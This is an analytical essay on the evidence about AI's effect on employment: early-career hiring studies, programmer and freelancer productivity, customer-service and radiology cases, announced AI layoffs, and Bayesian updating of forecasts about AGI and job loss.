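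By contrast, government payroll data show a fall in young workers' employment in the industries most exposed to AI. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau paper, compares industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring of young workers dropped abruptly at the release, relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, or about 3 of the 12 points, but not the sudden drop in hiring. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

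Neither interest rates nor AI easily explains an immediate drop. Interest rates had already been rising for eight months by then, and few firms could have automated any jobs within weeks of first seeing a chatbot. Employers might have stopped recruiting because of what they expected AI to do, but that is hard to prove.

The causes may also have changed over time. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review of the evidence by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, points out that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline was not notable until 2024. AI models were much better by then, and many more firms used them.

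### Remote work as a rival cause

Many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on the two measures. They argue that remote work makes beginners less attractive to employers, because beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn less from colleagues. One study they cite found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18 percent more feedback on their code.

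Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a relative fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 in occupations that scored two standard deviations higher. When they included both measures, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

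Firms that actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 also went on to hire a smaller share of juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of the exposure scores.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result. When they followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams define a junior, since the payroll study uses age and the study of online profiles uses the seniority of the role.

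Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks help separate the two explanations because their jobs are highly exposed to AI but mostly can't be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that can't be done from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI. Remote work can't easily explain that, although older software was already taking over some of the work in such jobs. The adjustment in the table above also suggests that remote work accounts for only a small part of the gap in the ADP firms. It could still account for much more of the change in the junior share across the four countries.

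### Do firms that use AI hire fewer juniors?

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) looked for firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations, rather than relying only on exposure scores. By March 2025, 10,433 of the roughly 281,000 US firms in the data had done so. These firms were large and employed about 16 percent of the workers.

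From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path in the adopting firms as in others. Within the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 percent in the adopting firms relative to the others, mostly because of slower hiring, while senior employment kept growing. The adopting firms' junior job ads also became less likely to mention tasks AI can do. In a separate test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment in these firms was unusually sensitive to interest rates.

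This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so remote work could explain some of this decline too. Hosseini and Lichtinger think the fall came too soon for firms to have automated much work. They suggest that employers cut hiring in anticipation of automation, and that junior jobs could return if AI proves less capable than those employers expected.

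In their 2026 revision, Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as in the United States. But it had not declined more in workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than in other workplaces, even when the employer also provided training and a company chatbot.

Across the exposed occupations, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8 percent. The study's margin of error allows a fall of at most 0.33 points in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and 43 percent of workplaces did. Chatbots in those workplaces could therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the decline.

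The American and Danish findings may both be right, because a firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its systems is probably trying to automate more work than a firm that tells its staff to use a chatbot.

Evidence from neighbouring countries is also unsettled. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study which found that employment in AI-related fields was falling among young workers and rising among older ones. However, the study attributed the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. NTNU, a Norwegian university that conducted a similar study, quoted an economist who said it was too early to tell.

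### Telling the causes apart

The evidence suggests that AI did not start the decline in early 2022 but has probably contributed to it since. The early date fits rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom much better than it fits AI. But hiring stayed weak after rates came down, and the weakness is concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. Both facts are harder to explain without AI. Nobody can yet say how many of the missing jobs AI accounts for.

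Researchers most need records that link individual workers' jobs and pay to the AI systems their employers run, with the date each system went into use. They could then compare similar firms in the same industry, with the same interest rates and remote-work policies, that automated a task a year apart. If junior hiring fell at each firm shortly after it automated the task, interest rates would be an unlikely cause.

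Another test is whether entry-level hiring falls in each occupation as AI becomes able to do its junior work. If AI is the main cause, hiring should fall in programming before many other kinds of office work, because agents became useful for programming first. Interest rates would be more likely to affect all these occupations at about the same time. The test would still be imperfect, because employers who expect AI to improve can stop recruiting before any software is ready.

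*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes much of young graduates' difficulty finding work to a low rate of hiring across the whole economy. If overall hiring recovers and graduates still can't get into occupations exposed to AI, that explanation will look much weaker.

### Could it become mass unemployment?

If AI is closing entry-level jobs, people who expect slow change can explain part of it. They already expected employers to adjust through hiring, and the growth in young employment elsewhere is the kind of movement between occupations they rely on. The speed would be harder for them to explain. Narayanan expects organisations to take decades to change, but a large effect within three years would mean that at least some employers could do without junior staff before reorganising much else.

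People who think the 2019 forecasts were merely early would expect AI to affect beginners first. AI can take over juniors' first drafts while someone more experienced still checks them, and later replace the checker, as in Infante's translation firm. If this is right, the decline should spread to older workers, but there is little sign of that so far. In the ADP data, employment growth among 26-to-30-year-olds was 5 to 7 points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, depending on the sample, and among people over 30 there was hardly any consistent difference. From about 2027, a fall in employment among people in their late twenties will be ambiguous, because that group will include people whom employers didn't hire at 22. Hiring and dismissals of experienced workers will be a better guide.

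The record fits least well with the view that people will keep their jobs but earn less. In exposed occupations, young people's employment fell and their pay held up. But pay within an occupation doesn't reflect the losses of someone who wanted to be an analyst and is now delivering food. Axios reports a ZipRecruiter survey in which 77 percent of recent graduates found a job within three months, up from 63 percent a year earlier, yet only a quarter said they were on their ideal career path. A ZipRecruiter economist said the new jobs could include fast food and delivery driving. Some of the predicted fall in pay may therefore come from people taking worse jobs.

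According to SIEPR, unemployment among new graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. That is well below the threshold for mass unemployment. Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear by 2030 would require a far steeper fall than the 11 percent in the ADP data.

Fewer openings for beginners could raise national unemployment only slowly. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If the same is true nationally, they hold at most about 16 million jobs, about 9 million of them in exposed occupations. An 11 percent fall in those 9 million would be about a million jobs. If employers in exposed occupations stopped hiring beginners altogether, they would shut out roughly 2.3 million people a year. Even if none of those people found other work or gave up looking, unemployment would take more than four years to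 rise by the 10 million people needed to reach a rate of 10 percent.

Unemployment would rise faster only if employers also dismissed experienced workers, and the payroll records show no sign of that up to June 2026. Without such dismissals, a long freeze on junior hiring might eventually cause a shortage of experienced staff, because today's beginners would normally replace them. That would strengthen the position of people already in work, unless AI could do their jobs by then.

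## Whether doing tasks faster leads to fewer jobs

Whether employers dismiss experienced workers depends largely on what they do with the time AI saves. AI first has to speed up a task. The worker then has to produce more of what the firm sells, not just finish more of that task. The firm then either finds buyers for the extra output or needs fewer people. The gain can disappear at any of these steps.

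### Programmers write far more code and release a little more software

Programmers took up AI early, and their tools record almost everything they do. In the first large trials, Microsoft, Accenture and another big company gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested the next lines of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. Agents that write whole programs came later, and their effects on coding are much larger.

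In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have passed review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target.

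AI explains only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change in output among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By their cautious estimate, AI raised output by 46 percent. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. The typical code change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target.

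The extra code then needed review. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring about quality, though some faults take longer to appear.

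The company doesn't seem to have used the gain to shrink its engineering staff. If total pull requests tripled while the number per developer doubled, about 50 percent more people must have been submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written code before. He and colleagues regard the company as unusually favourable for AI because it didn't limit developers' spending on the tools.

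In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much broader sample of over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
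| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

Most of the gain is gone by the last row. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code, test the product and publish it, and AI had not sped up those steps nearly as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. Their estimate is slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. The 30 percent rise in releases is also within the 50 percent limit implied by Narayanan's estimate of how much of the job is coding.

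Some of the remaining gain disappeared when the software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps from mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or users haven't found them yet. Many apps are already free, so cheaper code can't lower their price, and people have limited time to use them. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that demand for software has no visible limit. But the marketplaces don't include most of the software that companies buy from one another or write for themselves, where demand may be much stronger.

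### Are there fewer programmers?

*The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021. In July 2026, unemployment was 2.8 percent in technology occupations and 4.3 percent among all workers, but employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 that month. The July figures come from the industry association CompTIA, as reported by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (2026).

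Job advertisements have partly recovered in some occupations exposed to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a large job site, found that US advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, and June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7 percent. Between May 2025 and May 2026, advertisements generally recovered most in the occupations most exposed to AI, where they had fallen furthest in the previous three years.

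The recovery in software job advertisements is too small to show that coding agents created demand for programmers, as Bessen's account of cotton would suggest. Advertisements were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level in June 2026, so they must have been about 37 percent below it when Claude Code appeared, and they have since regained only a quarter of the loss. Occupations whose advertisements fell furthest also have the most room to recover, with or without AI.

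Beginners have gained the least from the increase in software job advertisements. Senior roles made up 71 percent of that increase in the year to May 2026, which is consistent with payroll data showing weak employment among young programmers. Employers also want people who can work with AI tools. Fortune reported that more than 47 percent of software job advertisements mentioned AI in April 2026.

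### Writers and translators who sell by the piece

Freelancers fared worse early on. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that studies of online marketplaces generally find that AI reduced demand or earnings for writing and translation.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) studied Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for individual projects. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less than comparable freelancers in other occupations. A strong record of past work did not protect them. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found a larger effect on the number of projects advertised. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for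 projects that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 percent relative to those it could not, with the largest fall in writing.

These losses appeared within months, while Danish employees showed no measurable change in pay or hours after two years. Freelancers are affected sooner partly because clients don't have to dismiss anyone. They buy each piece of work separately, and a client who tries a chatbot instead doesn't place the next order.

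Freelancers also tend to sell the task that AI does. Suppose a shop employs a writer who spends 40 percent of her week drafting product descriptions and the rest interviewing suppliers, planning campaigns and checking facts. If AI writes the drafts, she has two free days a week, and her employer will probably find other work for her. A freelancer who sells the same shop only product descriptions loses the whole fee. Someone still has to decide what the descriptions should say and check them, but the client was already doing that.

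A fall in orders on one platform can be larger than the overall loss of paid writing work, because some of the work may have moved to employees who use AI. The studies also cover only the first year or so of chatbots. Machine translation was already good before ChatGPT, so translators' employment had been under pressure for longer, but it did not collapse. US employment of interpreters and translators fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2024.

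### Customer service

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, was one of the first large studies of generative AI in the workplace. It followed 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them software that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. The software predates ChatGPT, and a person still sent every reply.

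If the number of problems stays the same, a 15 percent gain means the firm needs 13 percent fewer agents, since 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87. Rising demand is less likely to save these jobs than programmers' jobs, because people contact customer service when something has gone wrong, and they won't have many more problems just because answering them costs the company less.

Newer systems also answer customers directly. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) used AI models to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. The estimate for customer service representatives rose from about 50 percent with the first chatbots to over 80 percent with models that can reason step by step. AI models may overrate what AI can do, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

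Some employers have made large cuts. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Others cut too many jobs and partly reversed the decision. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies in August 2025 after its new voice bot failed to reduce the workload as expected.

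The reversals show that these employers misjudged what AI could do at the time, but they are weaker evidence that the jobs are safe. Klarna kept its assistant, which the company estimated was doing the work of more than 800 agents by late 2025. Klarna wanted human agents mainly for customers who asked for a person or whose problems were too difficult for the assistant.

### Why there are still radiologists

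Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five years. In 2025, US hospitals were short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, or roughly a tenth more after inflation.

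Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. In a study Mousa cites, they spent only 36 percent of their time reading them and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising examinations and teaching. If AI made the reading instantaneous, a radiologist could handle 56 percent more patients (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56), and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before only if the number of scans rose by as much.

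The number of scans has not had to rise that far, because AI has saved radiologists little reading time. Many programs detect one condition in one kind of image, and some do worse on a new hospital's scans than on the ones their developers used for testing. Hospitals and insurers generally want a doctor to take responsibility for the result, so the radiologist looks at the scan anyway. Meanwhile, doctors have kept ordering more scans for an ageing population.

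The gain in radiology was therefore lost much earlier than in programming, before radiologists had saved much time. Rising demand explains why radiologists became scarce, but it has not yet been tested by a large increase in how much work each of them can do. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. We can't tell from the record whether he is right about the direction, because hospitals have hardly tried letting AI read most scans alone.

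### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. It doesn't check whether the reason is true or whether the cuts go ahead.

Job cuts can be difficult to sort by cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' July *Challenger Report* (2026) gives two examples. Visa announced a 7 percent staff reduction and said that AI would reshape its work, so Challenger counted all of those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, removed 12 nursing positions after adopting software from a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union blamed AI, but the hospital called that misleading and didn't explain what the software was. Challenger put those cuts in a separate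 category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which had 20,219 cuts in 2025.

Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent, to 692,510. Much of that fall came from the end of the previous year's mass cuts in government, but cuts outside government also fell, by roughly 23 percent. Employers therefore blamed more job cuts on AI while announcing fewer cuts overall.

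The AI total also averages only about 13,000 a month, while US employers laid off or dismissed around 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025.

The monthly figures are too erratic to measure the steady replacement of workers. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026), then for 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Much of the November jump may come from Procter & Gamble, an Ohio company that said that month it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply workforce by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products for November and 15,790 in Ohio, both far above the year before. If most of those cuts are Procter & Gamble's, the November figure includes jobs that the company will cut over four years.

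Employers also have reasons to overstate or hide AI's role in job cuts. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said naming AI can please investors but put off current and future employees. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, said the labour data did not show AI replacing large numbers of workers, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

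A company can cut jobs because of AI without AI doing any of the work. Challenger said in March 2026 that technology companies were replacing some programmers with AI, while companies elsewhere were moving money from jobs to AI (Quartz, 2026). A firm that replaces support agents with a chatbot needs fewer agents for as long as the chatbot works, and may need even fewer when it improves. But a firm that cuts its marketing team to buy chips has to leave some marketing undone or ask the remaining staff to do more, and it could rehire once it spends less on chips.

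Amazon announced 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while planning to raise its capital spending from $133 billion to as much as $200 billion, according to Fortune. If each of those jobs cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the planned increase. Savings of that size could help pay for AI, but the need to fund it is at best a partial explanation for the cuts.

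### What employers now advertise for

Employers can also respond to AI by changing what a job involves. Occupation-level statistics don't capture this, because a bookkeeper who now advises clients while software does the bookkeeping is still counted as a bookkeeper. Wang and colleagues therefore studied the text of 9.4 million job advertisements, sampled from more than 188 million that US employers posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and assess whether AI could greatly reduce the time each task takes.

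The average exposure of advertised work rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues split the fall into two main parts: a shift in advertisements toward less exposed occupations, and a drop in exposure within occupations. Suppose, for example, that half of all advertisements are for bookkeepers, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, only 40 percent are for bookkeepers, and their exposure has dropped to 0.7 because the advertisements no longer mention data entry. The average is now 0.4.

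- Hiring fewer bookkeepers and more nurses, with no change in either job, would lower the average by 0.06.
- Changing the bookkeepers' tasks, with no change in the mix of jobs, would lower it by 0.05.
- The two overlap by 0.01, because the change in tasks now affects fewer bookkeepers.

From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts in which jobs employers advertised explained 52 percent of the fall in exposure, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs explained 39 percent. The rest came from the interaction of the two. For senior jobs, the shift between jobs explained 71 percent. The causes were more mixed for junior jobs, so beginners may face different work as well as fewer openings.

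The 39 percent is evidence that many firms are reorganising work around AI, and sooner than we would expect if the process took decades. It is not conclusive, because an advertisement describes the job an employer wants to fill, which may differ from the work the recruit does. The 52 percent is harder to interpret, because part of it may be due to the decline in advertisements for exposed occupations that began before ChatGPT. Neither percentage measures how many jobs AI has removed, because both concern the content of advertised jobs, not their number.

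### When AI does everything the customer pays for

In all these occupations, the effect on jobs has depended heavily on how much of the finished product AI could supply. Faster coding or image analysis leaves plenty for people to do, because a programmer's employer needs working software and a hospital needs a diagnosis that someone will take responsibility for. A client who orders a product description needs only the text, which AI can write. Customer service falls in between, because AI can deal with a lost password from start to finish but may fail with an angry customer whose refund went to the wrong account.

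Most of this evidence therefore concerns AI that does part of a job, and it can't show what would happen if AI did all of it. The closest cases are freelance writing and simple support requests, where AI has sometimes supplied everything the buyer wanted and workers have lost orders or jobs. When AI supplies everything the buyer wants, extra demand creates no more work for people, as with Infante's translation firm. The displaced writers and support agents could still look for work that AI couldn't do, but they would not have that option if AI could do essentially all paid work.

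The software company's experience also suggests that the remaining human steps may not be permanent. When reviewers could not keep up, the company let AI do more of the reviewing, and the share of changes it had to undo did not rise. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues' estimates are for tools that could not publish a release by themselves. If agents take over testing, review and release as well, the 30 percent gain in finished software could become much larger, and programmers would lose much of the work that has kept them employed.

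## How far the record should move forecasts about AGI

The record since GPT-4 should change some forecasts about AGI more than others, depending on what the forecaster expected beforehand. Low unemployment is strong evidence against the view that capable AI would eliminate most office jobs within a few years. It is no surprise to people who expected little to change until AI could do whole jobs, or to people who think there will always be work.

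### Three hypotheses and one observation

Most of the forecasts fit one of three hypotheses:

- Fast disruption: AI causes mass unemployment within a few years of learning to do much of what office workers do, well before AGI.
- Threshold: little happens to overall employment until AI can do whole jobs unsupervised, and then a great deal happens.
- Lasting employment: most people who want a job can find one even after AGI, though it may pay badly.

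Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. For each hypothesis, we multiply the prior, which is the probability we gave it before seeing the evidence, by the likelihood, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. We then divide each product by the sum of the three products to get the revised probabilities.

The numbers below are invented. The evidence is that US unemployment stayed low from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2025.

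| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of low unemployment | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast disruption | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Lasting employment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Fast disruption has a likelihood of 0.1 rather than zero because retirements and low immigration could have hidden the job losses. The other two likelihoods are below 1 because an ordinary recession could have raised unemployment anyway. The threshold hypothesis has the slightly lower of the two because AI might already have been able to do whole jobs in a few large occupations.

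The evidence cuts the probability of fast disruption by nearly four-fifths. It barely changes the relative odds of the other two hypotheses. The threshold hypothesis goes from 1.5 times as likely as lasting employment to 1.33 times as likely.

The chance that employment survives AGI still rises substantially, from 20 to 38 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from fast disruption becoming much less likely, which shifts its probability to the other hypotheses. Someone who never believed in fast disruption, and started with 60 percent on the threshold hypothesis and 40 percent on lasting employment, would move only to 57 and 43 percent. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about how much the same low unemployment should change their minds.

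### If GPT-4 was weaker than forecasters imagined

The likelihood of 0.1 assumes that GPT-4 was the kind of system believers in fast disruption had in mind. They may have imagined something stronger, such as a machine that could take over a clerk's job by working through a day's tasks without help, which GPT-4 could not do. If so, low unemployment up to 2025 was much less surprising, and a likelihood of 0.5 might be fairer.

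This defence is open to abuse, because anyone whose forecast fails can say afterwards that they meant a better machine. Few people wrote down in 2019 what level of capability would cause the disruption, so we often can't check what they meant. A fair test is whether the forecaster would have accepted GPT-4's abilities as enough to cause the disruption if someone had described them in advance.

The excuse also gets weaker as AI improves. By November 2026, agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and US unemployment had fallen to 4.0 percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of unemployment still being low in late 2026, given that it was low until then, is 0.2 under fast disruption, 0.7 under the threshold hypothesis and 0.9 under lasting employment.

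| Evidence counted | Fast disruption | Threshold | Lasting employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Low unemployment to 2025, if GPT-4 was what forecasters had in mind | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Low unemployment to 2025, if GPT-4 was weaker | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Low unemployment to late 2026, if GPT-4 was weaker | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

If we assume GPT-4 was weaker, fast disruption is still the most likely hypothesis at the end of 2025. After another year of low unemployment and much better AI, its probability falls to about what it was in the first calculation.

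The last row is also the first with real evidence that distinguishes the other two hypotheses. If agents are getting close to doing whole jobs, some occupations should be starting to shrink quickly under the threshold hypothesis, so continued calm counts slightly against it. Someone who thinks agents are still far from doing whole jobs would give the calm less weight and might use 0.85 instead of 0.7, which gives 0.49 for the threshold hypothesis and 0.39 for lasting employment.

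A second period of low unemployment is also weaker evidence than it seems. If retirements kept job losses from raising unemployment in 2025, they probably still did in 2026. Many firms have also had capable AI agents for only a few months.

In Anthropic's scenario paper, Korinek, Jones and their co-authors write that the muted labour data fit both a world in which AI's effects stay small and the very beginning of an extreme scenario, which supports treating the two hypotheses as nearly indistinguishable for now. In their model, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to be informative, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

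### The case for a larger update

One argument for moving forecasts further is that predictions of mass job loss have a poor history. In their March 2026 report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory recall a well-known study that judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. They add that the US government's forecasts for each occupation have usually got the direction right but have added little to what simply extending past trends would predict.

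This history is a good reason to start out thinking fast disruption is unlikely. It is a weaker reason to expect employment to last, because in none of these cases could a machine do nearly everything that people are paid to do.

The Guardian's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn’t coming anytime soon* (2026) points out that US labour productivity grew more slowly in the first three years of the current AI era than in the information technology boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be rising quickly. But that boom came more than twenty years after the microprocessor went on sale, so the article is comparing the start of AI's spread with a late stage of the microprocessor's. The slower growth is therefore better evidence against fast disruption than against a large effect later.

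### Who has changed their mind

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported. He also said that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its predictions about the technology were "roughly right" but its predictions about the social and economic effects were "pretty wrong", according to Carrier Management (2026).

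His admission is a clear example of the update in the first table. He predicted the capability correctly but not its effect, so he gave up the assumption that one quickly follows the other. He also said he didn't expect a jobs apocalypse, but his evidence was about what had happened so far. OpenAI also has an interest in reassuring people, since fear of unemployment makes AI companies unpopular.

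Whether Dario Amodei has softened his forecast is harder to say. His statements since May 2025, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces, have gone back and forth:

- In May 2025 he made his forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment by 2030.
- In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work.
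- In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.
- In June 2026 he returned to the possibility of lasting job losses.

The remark from May 2026 is reassuring only if demand also grows tenfold. It no longer applies once AI can do the last 10 percent, so it is compatible with the threshold hypothesis.

The June statement comes from Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that there is "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this may be an intrinsic property of a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He denies being a "prophet of doom" and says he has issued his warnings so that companies and governments can prepare. His language is softer than in his earlier forecast, which gave a percentage and a deadline. But he has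 not withdrawn the earlier figures, and *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still attributed the five-year warning about entry-level jobs to him in late November.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030, though Lichtenberg presents it as a rebuttal. McCrory attributes the calm to AI being very uneven. People don't use Claude for every task of any occupation in O\*NET, and complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. The threshold hypothesis predicts this for the period before AI can do whole jobs. Two months later, McCrory co-authored the scenario paper, whose extreme case has unemployment near 12 percent by 2030.

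### Shorter timelines, for other reasons

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved in the opposite direction from Altman, for reasons that had little to do with the labour market. In a 2025 interview he gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. By November 2026 he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

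Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that in 2024 AI models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and that in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is starting to automate proofs but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want to know which changes make a model train better, and a system that tries thousands of them could find out without any new theory. The weak point in Patel's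 argument is that AI would still have to move from research to the untidy work most people do, which often has no quick test of success.

Patel doesn't claim that current models can do that work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic abilities to learn. If he is right, low unemployment today is unsurprising.

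Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He puts the chance of an explosion in AI progress over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it could to justify high confidence.

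Even Erdil's timeline seems to have shortened. Metacast's 2025 podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would put AGI around 2055, though a title is a rough guide and "AGI" may not mean full automation. He now expects AI to be able to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027.

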